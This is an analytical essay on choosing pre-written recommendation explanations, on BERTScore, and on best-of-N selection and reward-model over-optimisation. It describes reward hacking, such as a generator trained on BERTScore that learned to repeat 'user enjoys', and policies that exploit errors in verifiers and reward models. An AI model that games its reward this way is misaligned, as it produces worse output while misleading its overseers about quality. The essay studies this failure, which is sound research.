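Recommender systems often give an explanation with each suggestion, such as why a user would enjoy a restaurant or film. A language model can write the explanation on request, but each call costs money and adds hundreds of milliseconds of delay. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026) have language models write the explanations in advance. Each pair of a user and a place gets a pool of up to 40 candidates, and a small model, the selector, picks one when the user makes a request.

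The paper's main finding is that LambdaRank picks higher-scoring explanations than selectors trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to LambdaRank's use of every candidate's label. The lead looks reliable, but the use of every label accounts for only part of it.

### The candidates and their features

The main test uses Google Local, a dataset of Google Maps reviews, with 5,000 user-place pairs for training and 2,958 for testing. Two language models, Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, write the candidate explanations from six styles of prompt. Some prompts ask for a paraphrase of reviews of the same place, and others ask for a synthesis of 25 to 33 words. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani report a pool of 40 candidates per pair, but their total of about 130,000 training candidates averages about 26 per pair.

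Writing explanations in advance saves time, but not necessarily money. An explanation written on request costs an estimated tenth of a cent. Building the pools for the roughly 8,000 pairs cost about $15, or 0.2 cents per pair, so a pool has to serve several requests before it becomes cheaper.

The selector receives 30 numbers, or features, for each candidate:

- Six compare the candidate with reference explanations from the training data, including its similarity to their average.
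- Four measure how well it fits the user and the place.
- Ten describe its wording and the review behind it. They include its length, the number of generic positive words, and whether it opens with "The user would enjoy".
- Ten record its origin, including the prompt style and the language model that wrote it.

Only the second group of features compares the candidate directly with the user and the place. Many of the others help the selector learn what a reference explanation usually looks like.

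### Similarity to a reference as the target

Each candidate's label is its similarity to a reference explanation. *XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) created the references by prompting GPT-3.5 to rewrite each user's review in at most 50 words and "explain why the user would enjoy the business". In one of the paper's examples, the review praises a restaurant's food and drinks but says the service was slow at first. The reference omits the slow service and adds a "cozy atmosphere" that the review doesn't mention. A candidate that also invented the atmosphere would get a higher label because it would be more similar to the reference.

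The similarity measure is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed to evaluate translations and image captions. Older measures such as BLEU count the word sequences that two texts share, so they handle paraphrases badly. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. It measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then computes:

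precision = the average, over the candidate's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the reference

recall = the average, over the reference's tokens, of the similarity to the closest token in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls if the candidate contains material unlike anything in the reference, and recall falls if it leaves out something in the reference. F1, which combines the two, is the target here.

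Even unrelated sentences get high raw scores, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divide by 1 − b. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the candidates. The documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, a software package that computes the measure, gives an example in which a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani use the same language model as that example, so their rescaled scores of 0.475 and 0.500 correspond to raw scores of about 0.911 and 0.916.

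### Results on a fixed pool

The simplest selector is a heuristic with no learning. PPO and GRPO train a small neural network to choose a candidate, with BERTScore as the main part of the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the same kind of network on pairs of candidates, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. LambdaRank uses 500 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a candidate's features and adds a small amount to its score. Distillation trains the neural network to imitate LambdaRank's scores.

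| Selector | BERTScore-F1, Google Local | Unique outputs, Google Local | BERTScore-F1, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.444 | not reported | 0.263 |
| PPO | 0.458 | 0.976 | 0.282 |
| GRPO | 0.470 | 0.951 | 0.283 |
| DPO | 0.475 | 0.909 | 0.294 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.477 | 0.925 | 0.283 |
| Distillation | 0.482 | 0.865 | 0.289 |
| LambdaRank | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.329 |

Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani trained each neural selector five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded 0.003. That figure reflects variation in training but not in the choice of test cases. For three related systems they also tested, scores on individual Google Local cases have a standard deviation of about 0.075. If the selectors' scores vary as much from case to case, the standard error of an average over 2,958 cases is about 0.0014, and LambdaRank's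 lead of 0.019 over distillation is far too large to be due to chance.

The MovieLens test is smaller, with 600 training cases, 300 test cases and 18 candidates per case. The standard error is about 0.004, so the differences among the neural selectors are hard to interpret, but LambdaRank's lead is still clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the references. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani say this avoids judging candidates against text from the same family of models, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family as Sonnet, wrote some of the candidates. The selectors' features record which model wrote each candidate, so a selector could learn to favor Haiku's text.

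The pool accounts for much of the result. XRec, which generates an explanation on request, has a published score of 0.431 on Google Local, lower than the heuristic's 0.444. The heuristic adds random noise to a score for paths through a graph of users, places and their attributes. The explanations in the pool don't come from such paths, so the heuristic may do little better than choosing from the pool at random.

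The pool may also have an unfair advantage over XRec. Some of its prompts use reviews of the same place, and Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani don't say whether they removed the user's own review, which is the source of the reference. Any such advantage wouldn't favour one selector over another, because all of them choose from the same pool. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani also don't report the score of the best candidate in each pool, so we can't tell how close LambdaRank comes to it.

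### Does the use of every label explain the lead?

At each step, PPO samples one candidate and learns from its reward, ignoring the labels of the others, while LambdaRank compares candidates throughout the pool. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani argue that this difference explains why LambdaRank outperforms PPO.

This explanation fits PPO best, but is incomplete even there. A single sampled candidate gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, but on average the estimate matches the gradient from all the labels. Ignoring labels should therefore slow PPO down without changing its objective. Because every label is available, the same network could also be trained on the exact gradient, calculated by weighting each candidate by its probability. That would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

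GRPO uses all the labels to some extent, because it normalises each reward against the whole pool. It scores 0.012 higher than PPO. When Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani added the same normalisation to PPO, its score rose by about 0.01, which they take as evidence that using more labels helps.

Some of GRPO's improvement over PPO could also come from removing the noise that the heuristic's score adds to the reward. PPO's reward gives a 10% weight to this score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 within each pool. If the rest of the reward is BERTScore multiplied by 100, the heuristic's score can change the reward as much as a 0.11 difference in BERTScore, which is twice LambdaRank's lead over the heuristic. The published formula for GRPO leaves the heuristic's score out.

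DPO fits their explanation less well. They train it on up to 80 pairs per case, choosing pairs where one candidate has a clearly higher BERTScore. Eighty pairs drawn at random from a pool of 40 would include about 98% of the candidates at least once. They call this training signal denser than that of PPO or GRPO, but later group DPO with the methods that learn from only one candidate at a time.

DPO is in fact close to a pairwise ranking method here. Its loss for a pair is

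loss = −log σ(0.1 × (the better candidate's log-ratio − the worse candidate's log-ratio))

where the log-ratio is the logarithm of a candidate's probability under the trained network divided by its probability under the untrained one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the scaled log-ratio as the score. Both DPO and LambdaRank therefore learn from pairs, though LambdaRank gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. DPO's lower score doesn't show that pairwise ranking is better than reinforcement learning.

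The models also differ in how they process candidates. LambdaRank applies the same trees to every candidate, so it can learn one rule from 130,000 examples. The neural network takes the whole pool as a single input of 4,096 numbers: 768 describing the user, 768 describing the place, and 64 for each of 40 positions. It has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about length in position 1 doesn't carry over to position 2. It also has about a million parameters and only 5,000 training cases. Using a network that scored each candidate with the same weights would make the comparison fairer.

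Distillation provides more evidence that the network is part of the problem. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani convert LambdaRank's scores for the whole pool into probabilities and train the network to match them. The conversion keeps the candidates in order, so a network that matched the probabilities exactly would always pick LambdaRank's top candidate. The remaining gap of 0.019 must therefore come from imperfect imitation. The paper attributes the gap to the conversion, which gives several good candidates similar probabilities, but this similarity can only make small errors in imitation more likely to change the network's pick.

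The MovieLens results also fit this account. LambdaRank's lead over PPO grows from 0.042 to 0.048, and its lead over DPO from 0.025 to 0.036. If the lead came from the labels, it should shrink, because learning from one label at a time ignores fewer labels with 18 candidates than with 40. MovieLens has far fewer training cases, which would hurt a large network more than a rule that treats all candidates alike.

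In the RecSys 2026 conference version, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani acknowledge another difference. LambdaRank learns from five grades of BERTScore instead of the exact values, and they can't rule out that these coarser labels help it. They propose training LambdaRank on exact scores and the reinforcement learning methods on BERTScore alone. That would make the targets more alike, but it would still compare trees with a neural network.

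### Higher similarity, less variety

LambdaRank has the highest similarity score and the lowest share of unique outputs. Ma and colleagues define this share as the number of unique sentences divided by the total, so LambdaRank's share of 0.808 means that it gave about 2,390 different explanations for 2,958 cases. Someone who sees only one copy might not mind the repetition, but it suggests that the selector often picks generic text. Several of its features reward closeness to a typical reference.

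Replacing the older Claude 3 Haiku with Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite effect. LambdaRank's share of unique outputs rose from 0.808 to 0.882, while its BERTScore fell by 0.002. Every learned selector's BERTScore fell by 0.001 to 0.006. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani think this is because the newer model writes more fluent and varied text, which is less like GPT-3.5's formulaic references. They didn't ask people to compare the explanations, so we don't know which users would prefer. They recommend keeping the older, cheaper model unless variety matters to the business.

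BERTScore can also miss factual errors. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) tested whether it scores a correct translation above incorrect ones, given the same reference. It did so in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU, but in only 43% of cases involving function words such as prepositions. It was least reliable when a wrong translation used much the same words as the reference. In an explanation, a small change, such as from "open late" to "not open late", matters a great deal to the user.

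Recommendation explanations show a similar problem. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) compared explanations from six systems with statements extracted from users' reviews. BERTScores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but a language model judged only 4% to 33% of the generated statements to be supported. The BERTScores may look better than they are, because unrelated sentences can score about 0.83 before rescaling. The order of the systems is more informative, since XRec was among the worst on text similarity but had the highest share of supported statements on four of the five datasets.

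An alternative is to rank short statements taken from reviews and check whether the user made them. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2026) trains language models to do this using the user's earlier reviews. Swapping in another user's history made the rankings worse, while changing the description of the product or place had much less effect, so the method does use information about the individual. But the reported gains imply an NDCG for the first position of only about 0.10 on Yelp, 0.15 on Amazon's beauty products and 0.21 on its toys. If each statement counts as either right or wrong, the top choice is right in about 10% to 21% of cases.

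### Training a generator on the same score

Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani also used BERTScore to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to write its own explanations. Within a few hundred steps, the model was repeating the phrase "user enjoys" five times in each output. The phrase is common in the references, which GPT-3.5 wrote when asked what the user would enjoy.

BERTScore's formula helps explain why repetition can raise the score. It matches each token in the candidate to the most similar token in the reference, and any number of candidate tokens can share the same match. Suppose an explanation has 20 tokens, and its raw precision and recall are both 0.90. Adding four copies of "user enjoys" adds eight tokens, if each word is one token. If each new token has a similarity of 0.98 to its match and recall stays the same, precision rises to 0.923 and F1 to 0.911. The rescaled score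 then rises from about 0.41 to 0.47. That gain is larger than LambdaRank's lead over the heuristic, even though the explanation is worse. The real gain could be smaller because repetition changes the context and therefore the tokens' vectors.

Training on similarity to a reference doesn't always fail this way. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three language models to follow instructions, with BLEU as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B improved the most, with its average score on four benchmarks rising from 34.3 to 44.6. It reached 45.9 when trained with a learned reward model and 35.3 with random rewards. People also judged the outputs from BLEU training to be about as good as those from training with the reward model.

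Two differences may explain why BLEU worked there. BLEU counts a repeated phrase only as many times as it appears in the reference, so if the reference had "user enjoys" once, five copies would score no better than one. The references also answered a wide range of instructions, so no single phrase could raise the score on all of them. Chang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human preferences about as often as BLEU did, but such agreement doesn't show how a metric would score text that nobody would normally write.

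Training on BERTScore can also have little effect. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs a text from another model's internal representation of it. One round of DPO on pairs chosen by BERTScore left BERTScore nearly unchanged and slightly reduced how much of the source's content the reconstructions kept. Pairs chosen by a language model acting as judge led to much better reconstructions, even though their BERTScore was lower. Because DPO used pairs collected beforehand, the model had less opportunity to discover a phrase that exploited the score and produce more of it.

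A fixed pool prevents the "user enjoys" failure because training changes only which existing candidate the selector picks. If no candidate repeats "user enjoys" five times, the selector can't return such a text, however highly BERTScore would rate it. The generator, by contrast, can produce a slightly more repetitive answer, receive a higher reward and become more repetitive in the next training step.

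The selector can still favour text that BERTScore overrates. It can learn that candidates opening with "The user would enjoy" tend to score well and choose them more often, which may be one reason for LambdaRank's repeated outputs. But the size of the pool limits how far the selector can move from choosing at random. With 40 candidates, the KL divergence from random choice is at most 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40, which the selector reaches if it always picks the same candidate. Training the generator has no such limit unless the developer imposes one, for example with a KL penalty. Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani don't say whether they used a penalty in their experiment.

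## Picking the best of many answers, and when more candidates stop helping

A developer who generates explanations on request, instead of choosing from a fixed pool, can keep adding candidates. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are a good way to test the effect of adding more. They are explanations, since each step gives a reason for the next, and a program can check the final answer without a human judge.

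### Verifiers for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained a scorer, which they called a verifier, as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on human solutions to the 7,500 training problems.
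2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer.
3. The verifier, a separate language model, learned to predict that label after every token of a solution.

On the test problems, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 answers to each problem, and a verifier of the same size picked the one it scored highest. This did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

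Generating more candidates helped up to 400 per problem, after which the system solved fewer problems. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the harm from wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching more candidates.

Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer improved the results. With 100 candidates, voting worked best among the top three to five, and with 3,200 it worked best among about the top 30. A wrong solution that scored too high can't win the vote alone, because other solutions must share its answer. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't carry over easily to explanations in prose.

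The verifier may not have checked the reasoning very closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. The labels also counted a solution as correct if it reached the right answer, even through faulty steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) addressed the second problem by having people label individual steps. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Their scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

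When this scorer chose among solutions from a model based on GPT-4, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The scorer beat both majority voting and a scorer trained only on final answers, and its lead grew as the number of candidates per problem rose to 1,860. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the step-by-step scorer picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

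The two large scorers learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling steps. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large step-by-step scorer in place of human labellers. The scorers trained on step labels still chose better solutions at every amount of data.

The choice of solutions to label may also have helped with large samples. Labelers saw mostly "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current scorer rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. These mistakes do the most damage in best-of-N, and they are rare in a random sample. In the smaller experiments, a similar method of choosing solutions achieved the same result with about 2.6 times less data.

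GSM8K is no longer a hard test. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, solved 84% with four worked examples in the prompt.

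Learned verifiers have since become more elaborate. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one type that gives a yes-or-no verdict on the answer, another that judges every step, and a third that writes out its reasoning before judging each step. Models trained against learned verifiers can still exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors in a step-level scorer without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and replaces the learned scorer with checks that a program can run on each step. Such checks suit tasks with formal rules, but nobody can write one that tests whether an explanation is clear.

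### What ranking accuracy buys

A simple model shows how much selection should improve answers at a given ranking accuracy. Take all the answers that a language model might give to one prompt. Let q be an answer's true quality and s its score, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. We can then write

s = ρq + √(1 − ρ²) × z

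where z is a standard normal error that doesn't depend on q.

For two answers drawn at random, the difference in quality and the difference in error are independent normal variables with the same spread. If we plot them as the two coordinates of a point, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The difference in quality changes sign along one line through the origin, and the difference in score changes sign along another. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). The scorer ranks the pair wrongly when the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Therefore

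ranking accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An answer with score s has an average quality of ρs. For best-of-N, therefore,

average quality of the pick = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 16, m(N) is 1.77. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, so the chosen answer is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random one.

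| Ranking accuracy | Correlation | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

In this model, accuracy is a very good guide to selection because a more accurate scorer does better at every N, and by the same ratio. Extra candidates are a poor substitute for accuracy because m(N) grows slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 log N. To match a 90% scorer with 16 candidates, a 75% scorer needs about 70 candidates and a 65% scorer needs more than 5,000.

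The accuracy in the formula refers to random pairs of the policy's own answers to one prompt. The two answers in a benchmark pair may differ more in quality, so a benchmark accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee the gains in that row.

The model also implies that more candidates always help, but Cobbe and colleagues found a decline after 400. It wrongly assumes that correct and incorrect solutions follow a normal curve, but its assumption about errors is the more serious weakness.

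### When a few errors are very large

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose a scorer with 90% accuracy has a fault that affects one answer in a thousand. The fault adds a bonus unrelated to the answer's quality, as BERTScore did for the repeated phrase "user enjoys". Every bonus is large enough to lift the answer above all the unaffected ones, and the bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest bonus scores highest.

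Only about 0.2% of pairs include a faulty answer, and the scorer still gets half of those right by chance. Its accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 89.92%, a change that a benchmark with a few thousand pairs can't detect. The effect on selection is much larger:

| Candidates | Gain without the fault | Gain with the fault | Chance of picking a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
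| 100 | 2.38 | 2.16 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | 1.13 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 3.66 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

With the fault, the gain peaks at about 130 candidates. At 10,000, the system might as well pick at random.

The varying size of the bonuses matters. If every faulty answer received the same large bonus, quality would still affect which of them won. The gain would fall to about 0.85 near 3,000 candidates, then recover to about 1.4 at 10,000.

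*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the average quality of answers above a score threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper limit and the score's error is independent of quality and has a tail that falls off faster than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

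The paper's main claim is that a KL penalty doesn't protect RLHF training from heavy-tailed errors, because a policy can make an extremely rare answer much more common with only a modest increase in KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain text with probability e^(−100). A policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.94. If the reward model scores that text highly enough, the average score can rise enormously.

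Best-of-N can't do this because it can only choose an answer that is among the N samples, which means it multiplies any answer's probability by at most N. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 6 this is 0.96, about the same as in the example above, but best-of-6 makes the rare text at most six times as likely, so the text would still almost never appear.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. For a broad family of distributions, including some with much heavier tails than the normal curve, the average score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. The paper concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failure possible in KL-penalised training. The bound limits how far selection can inflate the score, but true quality can still fall, as it does in the table.

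### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Finding where real reward models fail in this way would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold reward model, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then used a small model's score to select answers or to train a language model, and measured the result with the gold model.

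In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the average gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be accurate very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

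The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. If β = 0.1, the peak is at a KL of 25, or about 200 billion candidates, so nobody would reach the decline through selection.

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and so a higher peak. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

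Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found only weak evidence for this. The result would be useful to anyone who tests reward models on stored pairs, but the pairs in this study came from the policy itself and the labels from the gold model, so they matched the optimisation setting much more closely than most benchmarks do.

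The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but each reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL is useful for measuring optimisation within one method but not for comparing the two. The methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty during training had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

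Averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score rose to 0.48 with best-of-10, which chose "A sponge". It fell to −0.34 with best-of-100, which chose an answer about a tornado that the small reward model scored higher. It rose again to 0.55 with best-of-30,000, which chose an answer about a pothole.

#### Why the gold score falls

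Gao and colleagues also analysed the case where a score is the true quality plus independent normal noise. If we measure quality and score from their averages, the average quality of answers with a given score is a fixed fraction of that score. The fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Such noise makes high scores overstate quality, but it never makes the gold score fall as the score rises. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so such noise can't be the whole explanation.

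They think the main cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length and keep preferring it where extra length makes an answer worse. Unlike the fault in the example above, this error is predictable from the text, so a policy can learn to produce answers that trigger it, while best-of-N can only find them by chance.

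Collecting new labels from the changed policy and retraining the reward model should help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages with a fresh reward model for each, the fitted curve implies

gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The improvement over a single stage is β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

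Unlike a group of people, a gold reward model shares its architecture with the small models and may share some of their errors, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### How many candidates can the data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a simple curve. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, then

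average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Knowing nothing about any other answer, a scorer can at best find the best of these, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n).

They recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the number of candidates worth drawing (N) grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons (pM).

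The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. In the proof, each answer's score is its expected quality given the data, so choosing a higher-scoring answer can't lower the expected quality. The theory also assumes that comparisons between some answers give no information about the others. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which makes them useful but also leads to errors on unfamiliar text.

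The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score reached with any number of candidate answers, N.

This peak rose linearly with √(log M). With the smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the peak's variation and log M for 99.0%, which is too close to show which curve is right. With the two larger models, √(log M) predicted the peak significantly better. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55.

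The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, though the fit was a little looser. It also held when they replaced best-of-N with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 answers. They didn't train a policy or collect human preferences, and list both as future work.

### Similar accuracy, different behaviour at N = 405

Duan and colleagues tested whether a different kind of reward model resists over-optimisation better. Their model describes each answer by non-negative features and uses weights to turn those features into a score. It encourages most of each answer's features, and most of the weights, to be zero, which is meant to stop the score from depending on many weak cues such as length. It also treats the features and weights as uncertain instead of fixing each at a single value.

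Duan and colleagues trained this model and a standard Bradley-Terry model on the same 40,000 comparisons. They generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL of 5, and scored the selected answers with a larger reward model as the gold standard. When both trained models used Gemma-2-2B as their base, the answers chosen by their model had the highest gold scores of the three methods tested, and those chosen by the standard model had the lowest. They describe the standard model's over-optimisation as severe.

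They also point out that the standard model gave its choices the highest scores of the three. That is weak evidence, because the scale of a reward model's scores is largely arbitrary, so the models should be compared on gold scores instead.

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the standard model had an accuracy of 74.5% and the new model 77.2%. If we take these figures at face value and assume normal distributions, they imply correlations of 0.70 and 0.75, so the new model should gain about 8% more at every N and both should keep improving. Severe over-optimisation doesn't fit that prediction. But the new model is also more accurate, so we can't tell from this test how much of its advantage comes from ranking typical answers better and how much from avoiding extreme errors.

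Reliance on length is one plausible source of such errors. Duan and colleagues tested reward models built on the older Gemma-2B, using pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The standard model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length, compared with 0.12 for the new model. The gold model's name indicates that it was trained on the same preference dataset as the models it judged, so it may share some of their biases.

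They also used a larger version of their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. They report that its average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0%, but the eight starting scores they list average 67.5%, so the gain is about 7.5 points instead of 12.2. Nearly all of the gain comes from a trivia test and a reading comprehension test, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 82.5%.

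## Reward models with known amounts of error

Duan and colleagues compared only two trained reward models, so their test can't show how policy quality varies with accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and put a different amount of error into each. More accurate reward models usually led to better policies, but models of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on the prompts and answers used to measure accuracy.

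### Ten models that take turns as the gold reward

Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets and kept 112,400 comparisons after filtering. They set aside 7,052 for validation and made ten versions of the rest, randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each, such as 0% or 15%. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on each version to get ten reward models.

Randomly flipping less than half of the labels doesn't change which answer wins most of its comparisons, but it makes the order harder to learn from limited data and pulls the scores closer together. Suppose judges always prefer answer A to answer B. With clean labels, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, but with 15% of the labels flipped, it is lowest when the model gives A an 85% chance of winning, which is a lead of 1.73 points. The reward models trained on noisier labels may therefore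 have more closely bunched scores as well as lower accuracy.

Each reward model was then used to optimize the same starting policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, in two ways. Best-of-N picked the highest-scoring of 1,280 answers to each prompt. For PPO, Wen and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using no KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a benchmark of about 2,700 prompts on chat, safety, code and mathematics, each with a better and a worse answer.

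Each of the ten models served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, or imperfect copies of it. A proxy's accuracy is the share of pairs it orders the same way as the gold model. This gives 90 combinations of gold and proxy, but they come from only ten reward models and ten PPO policies.

### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimising for a proxy instead of the gold reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation changes which answers the policy gives.

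Exact regret requires the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a language model. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate it with the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold score after optimising for the proxy − gold score at the start) / (gold score after optimising for the gold reward − gold score at the start)

Both optimisations use the same settings. Suppose the average gold score starts at 1, and rises to 3 after optimising the gold reward and to 2.5 after optimising a proxy. The regret is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from the gold reward. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse.

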